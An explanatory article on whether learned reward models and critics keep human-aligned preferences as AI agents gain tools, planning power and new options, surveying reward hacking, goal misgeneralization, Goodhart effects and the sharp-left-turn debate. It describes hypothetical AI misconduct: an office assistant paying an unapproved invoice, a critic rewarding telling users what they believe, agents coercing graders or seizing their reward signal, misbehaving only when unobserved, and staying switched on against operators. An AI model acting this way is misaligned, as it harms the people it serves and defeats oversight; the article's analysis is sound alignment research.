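# Whether learned reward models keep their preferences as agents gain new options

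## Learned reward models, critics and new options

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, action or outcome. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, gets a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. A learned score helps when nobody can write the goal as a formula, as with writing a helpful email. Most people can still tell which of two emails is more helpful, and a network can learn from many such choices.

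Those choices cover only what the system could do at the time. When it later gets new tools, plans further ahead, or ends up in surroundings that respond differently, the learned score has to rank options that no person ever judged. The blogger simonskade, in *[Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, raises the problem with an imaginary chatbot whose scoring network learns from human feedback. In training, the chatbot prefers the nice option among those available. An AI able to take over the world and build advanced nanotechnology would have far more options, and it is not obvious which would rank highest.

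### The parts of an agent that ranks its options

A small company might use a software assistant to read its inbox, draft replies and keep its calendar. Some months later, the company might connect the assistant to a bank account and the office network.

The *reward function* is the rule or process that scores what the agent does during training. It can be very simple. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a thermostat that earns 1 when the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. For the office assistant, the reward function might be a manager who reads and grades each draft. No manager can grade a million drafts, so developers train a reward model to grade them instead. The reward model is a *proxy*, a measure that agrees with the intended goal in training but can differ from it elsewhere.

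Most reward models learn from pairs. A rater sees two replies to the same email and picks the better one. The standard assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model, is that each reply has a hidden score r and that the chance of a reply winning depends only on how far its score is ahead:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1.5 gives about 0.82, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). According to Lambert, developers usually start from a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number.

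The formula uses only the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory (Zhao, 2026), shows that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means that a response is likely to beat one that scores 2 for the same prompt, not that it is acceptable. Zhao also points out that a reward model's behavior away from the labeled comparisons is extrapolation, untested by the training data. The network will output a number for a description of a bank transfer just as it does for an email.

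A *critic*, or value function, predicts the total future reward from a situation or plan. A reward model might score one finished reply, while a critic would estimate how much reward is still to come if the assistant leaves the email until Monday. That estimate depends on what the agent does next and how its surroundings respond, so a critic's rankings can go out of date even when the reward function stays the same. Informal writing often uses "critic" for any learned component that scores plans.

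A *world model* predicts the results of each action. The *actor* proposes or chooses actions, and developers train it with the critic's scores. The *policy* is the agent's overall rule for choosing actions in each situation.

Some agents use these parts to plan. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, walk through PlaNet, an agent from 2018. PlaNet estimates its current state, generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts with its world model where each sequence would lead, and adds up the reward that its reward model assigns along the way. It then refines the candidates and repeats. An office assistant on this plan would imagine several ways of handling an email, score each one, and carry out the winner:

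choice = the option o in O with the highest r(o)

Here O is the set of options that the assistant can carry out and has thought of. If a company gives the assistant access to a bank account, O changes but r does not.

### What today's language models have

Most language models do not work like PlaNet. According to Lambert, developers around the time ChatGPT came out trained a language model on roughly 10,000 example conversations, trained a separate reward model on comparisons of replies to roughly 100,000 prompts, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. Direct preference optimization, which Zhao derives from the same pairwise formula, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

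Human preferences are now only one source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others: automatic checks, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution, and rubrics, where another language model grades a response against a list of criteria. Lambert reports that in some recent recipes, developers train several specialist models with reinforcement learning and then train one final model to reproduce their skills, so the reward shapes the final model less directly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had nine such specialists.

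Critics have an even smaller role. The training algorithm PPO uses a critic, an extra copy of the language model, to predict the remaining reward at each word fragment, then compares the actual result with that prediction. GRPO, a later algorithm from DeepSeek, drops the critic and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt.

After training, the language model usually acts without input from any of these graders. The office assistant, for example, writes its email or calls its banking tool directly. The main exception is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes several answers and a reward model picks one.

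A finding about a reward model bears only indirectly on a deployed assistant. During training, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model ranks highly, so a flawed ranking can shape it. After training, the ranking that matters is whatever training left in the policy's own weights, and nobody can read that off as a list of scores. Ngo and colleagues use "internally-represented goals" to cover both an explicit reward model inside a planner and learned representations that do the same job inside a single network. In 2022 they considered it an open question how much such single networks plan, if at all. simonskade also grants that the chatbot with a separate critic is a simplification, and adds that current language models start out from human reasoning, which probably has a lot to do with why they are mostly nice.

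### Three ways in which options grow

An *option*, in what follows, is any action, plan or outcome that the agent can bring about.

New tools let the assistant take new actions. With the bank account, it can pay an invoice, whereas before it could only write about one. With network access, it can delete a shared file or change a colleague's calendar.

Better search and planning can give an agent new options even when its tools stay the same. An assistant with an email account could always write to a customer in the manager's name and promise an unapproved refund. It will probably never find that plan if it compares five drafts, but it might if it compares fifty thousand multi-step plans. More accurate prediction has a similar effect. Ngo and colleagues note that a better world model would normally help a planner make fewer blunders, but if its reward model is systematically biased, the planner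 may simply become more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

The *dynamics*, meaning how the environment responds to each action, can also change while the assistant stays the same. Suppose the accounts department installs software that releases a payment whenever the word "approved" arrives from the assistant's address. Typing that word used to produce only a line of text, but now it moves money.

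All of these are cases of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. But much distribution shift involves no new options. If customers start writing in Portuguese, the assistant faces unfamiliar input but has the same few actions available, so a failure there would be weak evidence of what it would do if it were given access to a bank account.

### Three things "keeping its preferences" can mean

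Suppose an office gets an email demanding payment of an invoice that nobody there recognizes. The assistant has three options before the upgrade, and access to the bank account adds a fourth. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Option | Learned score | Order the staff would give |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a polite reply and ask the manager whether to pay | 2.0 | 1 |
| Forward the email to accounts without comment | 0.5 | 2 |
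| Leave the email unanswered | −1.0 | 3 |
| New: pay the full sum at once from the company account | 3.0 | 4 |

Keeping the same preferences can mean *stable order*, where the old options keep their ranking relative to one another. The order is stable here because the upgrade does not change the scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Any fixed scoring function guarantees this, because it scores each option independently of the others. The guarantee no longer holds if developers retrain the network, or if the assistant comes to expect different consequences from an old action, since it is then scoring a different outcome.

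A stronger meaning is *extended agreement*, where the match with human judgment carries over to the new options. The reward model in the example fails this test. By the pairwise formula, it predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer immediate payment to asking the manager, but the staff would rank immediate payment last. This could happen because, in every comparison among the three old options, the better one was also more likely to settle the matter and satisfy the sender. The comparisons can't distinguish a network that learned "settle the matter and satisfy the sender" from one that learned "settle the matter with the manager's authority", because both would fit the data perfectly.

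The meaning that matters most directly in practice is *acceptable top choice*, which requires that the highest-ranked option still be one people can accept. This condition also fails, because a planner would now pay the invoice.

Extended agreement does not determine whether the top choice is acceptable. If the new option scored 1.5, the reward model would wrongly rank it above two options that the staff prefer, but the assistant would keep asking the manager. Conversely, a reward model could order a hundred options exactly as people would, except that it puts the worst one first. It would get only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs wrong, which is 98% agreement, but the planner would pick the worst option every time.

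An AI may only need an acceptable top choice to be safe. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls contexts in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the AI's motivations only have to produce safe behavior on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. An assistant could then have odd preferences across most of its new options, as long as those preferences don't lead it to choose an odd option when real money is at stake.

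Nobody disputes stable order, because it follows from the arithmetic. People disagree about extended agreement and acceptable top choices, and rechecking the old options doesn't test either of them.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a proxy while doing badly on the intended goal. Ngo and colleagues retell a case in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the human supervisors gave the claw high reward.

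*Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. If an assistant makes a mistake on the bank's payment form and sends money to the wrong account, that is instead what Ngo and colleagues call capability misgeneralization, a more ordinary failure.

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization differ in what reward the bad behavior would have received in training. If the manager grades the assistant each Friday by counting complaints, an assistant that pays every demand would get top marks while the company lost money. This is reward hacking, because the scoring was wrong. In goal misgeneralization, the scoring was right on every case it covered, but the assistant learned something else that happened to fit those cases. For example, the manager would have given a terrible grade to any unapproved payment, but none came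 up in training because the assistant had no bank account. Once it has an account, the assistant might pay strangers promptly and accurately.

The distinction is less clear when a learned reward model sits between the manager and the assistant. In the invoice example, we can say that the reward model has generalized badly, judging by what the manager wants, or that the planner is getting a high score from the reward model that it does not deserve. Authors label such cases differently depending on which score they have in mind.

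Two further terms describe how a search finds these errors. *Overoptimization* is searching so hard for a high proxy score that true quality falls. It need not look strange, since the assistant's replies might get a little more flattering with each round of training until they stop being useful. An *extreme strategy* is an option far outside anything seen in training that a learned score still ranks highest. *Context disaster*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a geometric reason to look for such strategies: a function often takes its most extreme values at a corner of its input space. Its example is an AI with the goal of producing smiles. While the AI is weak, its best method is to make people happy, but once it has molecular nanotechnology, the best method is to build enormous numbers of microscopic smiley faces.

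## The argument that a pattern-based critic fails when options multiply

The invoice example assumed that a learned score could match human judgment on every old option and still rank a bad new option first. In a January 2026 post, simonskade gives reasons to expect this of the imaginary chatbot with a separate critic. The actor proposes a reply, and the world model predicts how the user will respond. The critic, which starts out with no human-like leanings, takes the world model's "thoughts" as input. These are long lists of numbers that encode things like whether the reply is correct and what the user will think of it. If the critic's score is high, the chatbot sends the reply; otherwise, the actor tries again. A person then grades the reply for being helpful, harmless and honest, and training adjusts the critic to predict those grades.

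Early on, the critic might respond only to whether the world model predicts that the user will say something like "great" or "awesome". Later it can compute something more complicated. If two functions predict the grades equally well, the critic is more likely to learn the one that is simpler for a neural network, which may not be the one that people find simpler.

### Honesty and its rival

Suppose the developers hope the critic will score honest replies highly. In this chatbot, a reply is honest if it matches what the world model represents as true. The world model probably already computes such mismatches, since people react badly to statements they can tell are false. The critic could use these mismatches to lower the score of a dishonest reply.

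But the world model also represents what the user believes, and a critic that penalizes mismatches with the user's beliefs would predict the grades better. If a user thinks an invoice is due in March when it is due in May, the chatbot gets a bad grade for saying May and a good one for saying March. Each such case weakens the honesty pattern and strengthens the pattern of matching the user's beliefs. simonskade thinks the two patterns are about equally complex, so the honesty pattern would end up weaker or might never form.

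Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user's beliefs match the world model in 950 of 1,000 graded replies. Both patterns predict the same grades in those cases, so only the other 50 can separate them. If the company hires graders who look up the facts in 40 of those 50, both patterns fit those 40 as well, because a grader who has looked up the due date believes the truth. The rival pattern still predicts the grades better in the last 10. More careful grading therefore makes the rival pattern produce honest replies more often, but it never makes honesty the better predictor. With perfect grading the two would tie, and the outcome would depend on which was easier to learn.

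There is good evidence that systems learn their graders' mistakes. Ngo and colleagues point to experiments in which language models trained on human feedback matched their answers to the supervisor's stated views, whether or not those were true. Some mistakes are systematic. A discussion titled *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* gives the example of asking people how much we should be willing to spend to save one child from leukemia. Most would say there is no limit, because any other answer sounds heartless, and an AI that took this literally would make terrible decisions.

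It is much less clear which pattern is easier for a network to learn. A counterargument in the same discussion is that people would lie more if they could easily work out when lying benefits them. Because working this out takes effort and others may catch them, simply caring about one's friends is a competitive strategy. Plain honesty might likewise be easier for a network than keeping track of each user's errors. In simonskade's chatbot, though, it would be only slightly easier, because the world model has to track the user's beliefs anyway.

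Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, is more pessimistic. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of the other person's beliefs, and Byrnes expects a system to learn the second first, because getting caught visibly annoys the other person. He contrasts this with a hopeful picture from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, in which the intended values are simpler than a detailed account of how people collected the data. Without needing an agent that plans, researchers could test which view holds for a particular network by training it on cases that fit both rules and then checking it on cases where the rules disagree.

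### From the nice option to a strange one

A real critic would probably use several patterns, and simonskade finds it plausible that it would be a "messy kludge of patterns" that happen to predict reward. For an office assistant, these might include a polite tone, a relieved customer and a closed task. In training, the nice option ranks first because it has more of these features than the other options. With vastly more options, the features can occur separately or combine in ways that no grader saw.

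simonskade's guess is that a far more capable agent would choose something that looks strange to us, such as filling the universe with text-like conversations that somewhat resemble collaborative problem solving. The details are only illustrative. Another possibility is that the critic has learned to track reward itself, in which case the agent might seize control of its reward signal or force people to give it good grades.

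simonskade also concedes that the critic might end up with a rough version of the intended values, especially with better alignment methods. Whether the result would then be a complete catastrophe or "just some value lost" depends on the details. This is a large concession. Any learned function could in principle fit its training data and go wrong elsewhere, so the argument needs reasons to think that this will happen and that the errors will be serious. Its steps rest on different kinds of support:

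| Step | Can experiments test it now? | Does it need an explicit search over plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Graders make predictable mistakes | Yes | No |
| A critic trained on their grades learns the mistakes too | Yes | No |
| The critic's score is a mixture of patterns | Partly, by studying the insides of networks | No |
| Some new options outscore the ones people would prefer | Yes for ordinary tools, no for the power to take over the world | No |
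| The agent finds such an option and chooses it | Yes, in small agents and with ordinary tools | For exotic options, mostly yes |
| The agent comes to rank whole futures | Not directly | It needs at least far-sighted planning |

An agent without an explicit search can still go wrong, because training reinforces whatever scored well. But training only reinforces what the agent tried, so it gives no direct reason to expect the policy to favor a plan it has never produced.

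### Does the critic inherit human concepts?

One reason to doubt the messy-kludge step is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that many kinds of mind, including AIs, will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. "Tree" is a likely example. If "helpful" is another, the critic could use the concept already in the world model. simonskade suspects that kindness and helpfulness are less natural than they seem to us, but guesses that helpfulness would not be extremely complex for an AI to represent.

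In the comments on the forum version of the post, *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, one reader argued that the hypothesis applies mainly to the world model. Natural concepts reflect structure in the environment, and only the world model is meant to mirror the environment, while the critic is meant to model the reward signal. The critic would still inherit many of the world model's concepts, because it takes them as inputs. It might also learn any natural structure in the reward itself, but a reward is a single number, so it has far less structure to learn than sensor data, which can be a whole image.

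Another commenter replied that a single number can carry a lot of information over the course of training if a smart judge assigns it in a rich environment. A rubric can convey much more than "a person preferred this one", and the language models that grade against rubrics have learned human concepts from their training text. The commenter called this a step in the right direction but still wasn't optimistic.

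Both commenters seem right about the part they describe. Shared concepts make simonskade's strangest outcomes less likely, because a critic built out of "customer", "payment" and "permission" has fewer alien patterns to maximize. But shared concepts don't help with the honesty example. "What is true" and "what the user believes" are both natural concepts in the world model, and which one the critic uses depends on the grades.

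### How better predictions can make things worse

The invoice example also shows how a better world model can make a biased planner worse, as Ngo and colleagues warned. Suppose the assistant already has the bank account, and its learned score is 2.0 for asking the manager, 3.0 for a payment that goes through and −1.0 for one that the bank rejects. A crude world model gives a payment a 50% chance of going through. The expected score of paying is then 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × (−1.0) = 1.0, so the assistant asks the manager. A better world model correctly puts the chance at 90%. Paying now has an expected score of 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 2.6, so the assistant pays, acting on a flaw in its scores that its poor predictions had hidden.

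Better predictions could also help. If the improved world model predicted the manager's anger the next morning, and the critic gave angry managers a low score, the assistant would go back to asking. But a model that predicts well may also predict what its graders will notice. Ngo and colleagues worry about policies with enough information about their own training to misbehave only where they predict that nobody will notice. Penalizing the misbehavior that supervisors catch may produce a better-behaved policy or one that misbehaves more subtly, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

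### Why a search might end at an extreme

None of this explains why the agent's favorite option should be bizarre. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, offered an explanation on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment.

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes an agent that must fill a cauldron and scores higher for more water. Four buckets would be enough, but four thousand score higher, so the agent floods the workplace. Its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other machines to carry the water. They then switch to a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less. The agent now raises its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by having many machines refill the cauldron repeatedly in case one breaks. Finally, the designers tell it to accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success.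 Flooding the workplace also meets that threshold, and the agent could still choose it if some other part of the agent, such as the routine that suggests plans, happened to favor it.

Yudkowsky relies on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general explanation for such results. An optimizer whose score covers only some features of a solution tends to push the others to extremes. For example, an agent that maximized only human safety would leave people no freedom.

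Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why developers can't easily fix this one case at a time. Each penalty removes one option but leaves similar options that serve the same goal almost as well. In its example, an AI with the goal of making people happy discovers heroin, and its developers penalize giving it to people. The AI moves on to cocaine. When the developers ban every drug they can name, it starts looking for a new one, and after further bans it plans an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily.

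Yudkowsky expects this problem only when the agent runs some kind of search, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighboring options, and the developers lack an exact definition of what they want. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because a designer can check every square. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches.

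Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* extends the worry to scores that are right on average. If U is the score an agent maximizes and V is what people really value, a search for high U will tend to land on options where U is too high compared with V, and a larger search will come across more such errors. Yudkowsky admits that nobody has yet stated the exact conditions convincingly. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gave a case where the curse does little harm. If U and V follow a joint bell curve and are positively correlated, choosing the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. An extreme score can therefore go with a very good outcome, so the argument depends on how the errors are distributed, which is an empirical question for a real critic.

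The argument also depends on the agent maximizing something. Paul, a commenter on the article about unblocked strategies, agreed that patching a maximizer looks hopeless, so he expected sensible developers to build something else. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was over whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would, and bet that even an agent designed to seek approval for its actions would do so at some point.

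### Does a capable agent have to hunt for high scores?

The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks it does not. He imagines a mother who can choose what her son will care about. She could make him care about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgment, he has a reason to fool her, and he will get better at it as he gets cleverer.

By contrast, the boy who cares about working hard considers a few plans and takes one that looks good. He doesn't look for the plan he would rate most highly, and he doesn't want to trick himself into believing that he worked hard. For example, when his friends are talking about a video game before class, he predicts that if he stays he will daydream through mathematics and learn less, so he makes an excuse and leaves.

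Byrnes similarly argues in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* (2023) that someone who loves the moon would not alter their own mind to believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they would judge that plan by their current values.

Turner is not optimistic about agents that try to get high scores from an evaluator, and is about 95% confident that developers will not train an evaluator that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence. Turner and Yudkowsky therefore expect similar trouble from such designs, but Turner denies that intelligent planning has to work this way.

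Critics of this view reply that the hard-working boy could read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent. Turner accepts that the boy could make such a mistake, but argues that the boy isn't looking for mistakes, whereas an agent that searches for high scores is.

A stronger reply is that an agent judges mistakes by its own values. If training left an agent that valued both diamonds and imitation diamonds, it could carefully avoid fooling itself and still fill the world with imitations, because it would not consider that a mistake. Byrnes's plan to find the concept "human flourishing" inside an AI and make the AI desire it has the same problem. The developers would have to know that they had found the concept of human flourishing, rather than the concept of a person saying the words "human flourishing" in a video.

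Others doubt that an agent can do without a learned score for judging its plans. When a task is new, there may be no examples to copy and no way to practice, so the agent can only imagine outcomes and rate them. Turner argues that imperfect values needn't be fatal, because the usual arguments that small errors lead to disaster assume an agent that seeks high scores.

Turner's objection weakens the argument that agents will choose extreme strategies. A planner that compares a few sensible ideas is unlikely to consider filling the universe with odd conversations. The objection is less reassuring about ordinary tools. The office assistant compared only four options, none of them exotic, and still paid a bill it shouldn't have. A narrow search protects an agent only from mistakes that a wider search would be needed to find, and an assistant with a bank account will consider paying whenever a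 bill arrives.

### When helpfulness has to rank whole futures

Even a critic with the right concept could fail. simonskade supposes that training has worked and the critic scores plans by how helpful they are in the ordinary human sense. simonskade thinks an agent that becomes superintelligent will stop comparing plans for its present situation and start ranking "universe-trajectories", meaning entire histories of the universe, including the future.

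Helpfulness doesn't readily give such a ranking, because it is mainly a property of actions. Asking the manager is helpful this afternoon, but it is unclear which of two possible histories of the next million years is more helpful. One could rank histories by how much help people receive, but an agent could then do well by manipulating people until they were easier to help. simonskade mentions this kind of manipulation as a possibility and acknowledges that the hard work of predicting the outcome remains undone.

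A goal that covers whole futures might look like *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, where their answers agree. simonskade considers this far too complex to aim for now and would use helpfulness only as an interim goal, for AIs that are capable enough to help with the harder problem but not superintelligent.

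This step has the least evidence behind it. Current experiments can't show how a superintelligent agent's preferences would change. An agent could also keep its preferences about how it acts, such as never paying without permission, without turning them into a ranking of futures. It is unclear whether those preferences would last alongside strong desires about outcomes. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a plan that needs both, and lists as a possible failure that desires about results may eventually squash desires to be honest and helpful.

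### Freezing the critic or updating it

A natural response to these problems is to keep correcting the critic as the agent's options grow. The opposite is to stop training it while its values still look good, which simonskade mentions as a way to keep a critic from learning to value reward itself. Byrnes argues that both are dangerous.

Byrnes imagines a future AI with two learning processes. One keeps improving the AI's picture of the world, and developers can't switch it off without making the AI useless. The other adjusts the AI's desires to fit the reward function, and developers could switch it off or limit it.

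If the AI keeps learning, its desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including its loopholes. An AI rewarded for positive human feedback might find that it can force people to give it, for example by kidnapping their families. An office assistant that kept learning from its manager's reactions to payments would soon stop making payments that upset the manager, but it might also learn which payments the manager never checks.

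If they switch it off, the AI has to apply old concepts to situations those concepts never covered. Byrnes asks what an AI with a fixed desire to be helpful would make of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith, which fits some of what we mean by helping and conflicts with the rest. A person would keep consulting their own moral feelings, but an AI without human social instincts would have no such feelings to consult. Byrnes thinks we overlook this difficulty because we consult our feelings automatically. When we ask whether some odd future counts as "human flourishing", he thinks we are really asking whether it seems good to us.

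Stopping training early wouldn't avoid the choice. It works when a network learns the right thing first and the loopholes later, but if Byrnes is right that "don't get caught" comes before "don't mislead", the critic is already wrong by the time training stops. Byrnes is more interested in updating some desires and not others, and suggests that human compassion works partly this way. We learn what other people's suffering means when they are in front of us, and we don't unlearn it when they are out of sight, even though hurting them then would have no consequences for us. Nobody yet knows how to build this into an AI, and Byrnes offers no plan.

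Developers of language models already use a cruder safeguard. When they train a model to score well on a reward model, they also penalize it for straying too far from its earlier behavior, because the reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to the examples that people judged. Byrnes doesn't think this would be enough for a more advanced AI, which would need to find unfamiliar strategies to be very useful.

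One reader of Byrnes's post doubted that AIs lack moral feelings to consult. The reader argued that language models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they absorbed from human writing and later training. The reader added that much of human morality comes from culture and argument too, citing utilitarianism, which few people before the 18th century would have found intuitive. Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that the strange cases people try on language models are not really new to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

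People also disagree about how bad a frozen critic's mistakes would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect an AI that slowly goes astray, or a good future that falls short of what it could have been. Byrnes leans towards blatant failures but calls this "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

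## What human evolution suggests about values under new options

As far as anyone knows, humans are the only minds that have greatly enlarged their own options. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they had no rockets, contraceptive pills or ice cream, all of which their descendants invented. Evolution had given people hunger, lust, fear of injury and other drives that led them, in the environment of the time, to have surviving children. Writers on AI disagree about how well those drives still do so, and about whether the answer has any bearing on machines.

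### Why skills might outlast values

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares predicts a "sharp left turn". He expects that some AI will become very good at subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that its good behavior will not carry over. In his words, capabilities (what a system can do) generalize further than alignment (how well its aims match the ones its developers intended).

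Humans are his main example. People reached the moon although their ancestors never had to build rockets to survive. Their drives did not shift in the same way toward spreading their genes. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They can't reason about *inclusive genetic fitness*, a measure of how well an individual's genes spread, including the copies that relatives carry. Humans can, and in principle they could eat and have sex only when it helped spread their genes. Instead they invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food.

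In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Yudkowsky says that "reality hits back" when someone has a false belief, because their predictions fail. He says a goal that suited the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere produces no such error. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates this with two flaws that training might leave in an AI. The first is a habit of starting the answers to logarithm problems with the digit 2. If the AI uses such an answer to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the results will make no sense, and it can track down the mistake. The second is a desire to make people psychologically dependent on the AI. The AI might notice this desire, but it would use its other desires to decide whether to keep it, and no failed prediction would show that the desire was wrong.

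People treat their own inherited flaws in much the same way. A student whose adrenaline spikes in a math test tries to calm down, because a reaction that helps with tigers gets in the way of the test. But hardly anyone tries to get rid of their interest in sex because contraception has cut its link to reproduction. Similarly, an office assistant that is wrong about the bank's closing time will correct the mistake when a payment bounces. But if it values satisfying whoever sent the email, it will see a completed payment as a success and have no reason to change.

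Soares also thinks that an AI's growing skill will damage its good behavior. An AI that learned to let its operators remove it from video games might later work out that it achieves more of whatever it wants by staying switched on. Human evolution gives little support for this claim, since nobody was trying to switch humans off. He adds that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expects AIs to give them before their behavior worsens anyway. He admits that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late.

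### Is evolution a fair comparison?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that human capabilities grew suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, as Pope supposes, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one small step. Once humans could teach each other, some of this learning survived. Even if only one ten-thousandth of it did, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't discard a billion learning steps for each one they keep, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

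Pope also makes an argument about values, which matters more here than the one about the speed of the leap. In Soares's example, the ancient world is training and the modern world is where the trained system met new inputs. Pope instead describes ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs of the same kind of system in different surroundings, because nobody alive today grew up in the ancient world. A child in a modern city, for example, learns what to like with ice cream within reach.

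Human evolution seems most comparable to keeping a reward function fixed while developers train new agents in environments with more options. It is less comparable to a frozen reward model that suddenly has to rank bank payments. People still find sweetness rewarding, but those who grow up near a supermarket learn different habits from that reward than their ancestors did. A company would be doing something similar if it kept its old grading rule and retrained its assistant with access to a bank account.

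Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), thinks this goes too far, because the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. A commenter on Pope's essay noted that human abilities jumped a second time, with farming and the complex societies that followed, long after people had begun to pass on knowledge. Pope's mechanism doesn't obviously explain this second jump.

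Pope still thinks AI could improve suddenly, either because AIs start to do AI research or because they gather their own training data. He worries less about the research. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and expects no pair of them to clash badly. He urges people to test this prediction. He worries more about AIs choosing their own training data, because this could create strange feedback loops that lead an AI away from values people would find acceptable.

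### Judging is easier than doing

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues the opposite of Soares's claim. He reasons that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one, and small children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Byrnes gives the example that he already opposes creating a plague, though he has no idea how to create one.

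Millidge thinks AI is in a similar position. Language models pick up human values from ordinary text because people constantly write about them. Reward models work reasonably well even though developers give them little attention. And an AI that is uncertain whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad.

This last suggestion only helps if the AI can tell that it is unsure. The reward model in the invoice example gave immediate payment a score of 3.0, which did not indicate that the model had never seen a payment before. The comparison with proofs is also limited, because everyone agrees on what makes a proof valid, but with a new option it is unclear whether the judge learned the right standard. Millidge grants that if developers trained a policy hard against a reward model with no other restraint, the policy could find the model's weak spots.

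Much of Millidge's case is about whether AIs will understand what people value. Soares expects them to understand it but doubts that they will care, so Millidge's evidence is strongest on a point that Soares doesn't dispute.

### Have humans really let their genes down?

Some critics accept the comparison with evolution but think that case turned out well. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and scores humans above 10,000 where a typical great ape species scores 1. A real failure, in his view, would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out, and no ruins of such a species have been found. Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), uses a broader measure that counts anything that lasts. She thinks humans might do astonishingly well by that measure,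 since they could spread through the galaxies, but she also sees a large chance that they will wreck things first.

Commenters on Cannell's post objected that natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to other genes, whether or not the total grows. A gene that slightly helps its carriers but harms the whole species can spread until the species dies out. Judged by relative frequency, people who could have more children and choose not to are doing badly. Byrnes points out that nobody bids their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Cannell replied that his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

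Grace's commenters objected instead that surviving and spreading out help with almost any goal, so a species would probably try to do both whatever it cared about. An AI with the wrong values might also survive very well, which wouldn't reassure its developers.

Soares and Cannell are partly asking for different things. Soares asks for extended agreement, as defined in the first section, which would require people to keep ranking options by how much they help their genes. People clearly don't, since they often choose a higher standard of living over another child. Cannell asks only for an acceptable result. It is hard to say whether humans have delivered one, because natural selection provides no standard for what is acceptable. If people one day replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, one could call this a triumph for reproduction or the end of it, and the whole history of life on Earth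 fits both descriptions.

### The designer who left

Byrnes avoids this problem by inventing a designer who can be surprised. In his story, a demigod called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to spread their genes as well as possible. She cannot put that goal into their heads, so she gives them brains that learn throughout life and a set of innate drives, such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it until people behave as she hoped, and leaves. Ev corresponds to the programmers of a future AI, the innate drives to its reward function, and a human lifetime to its training.

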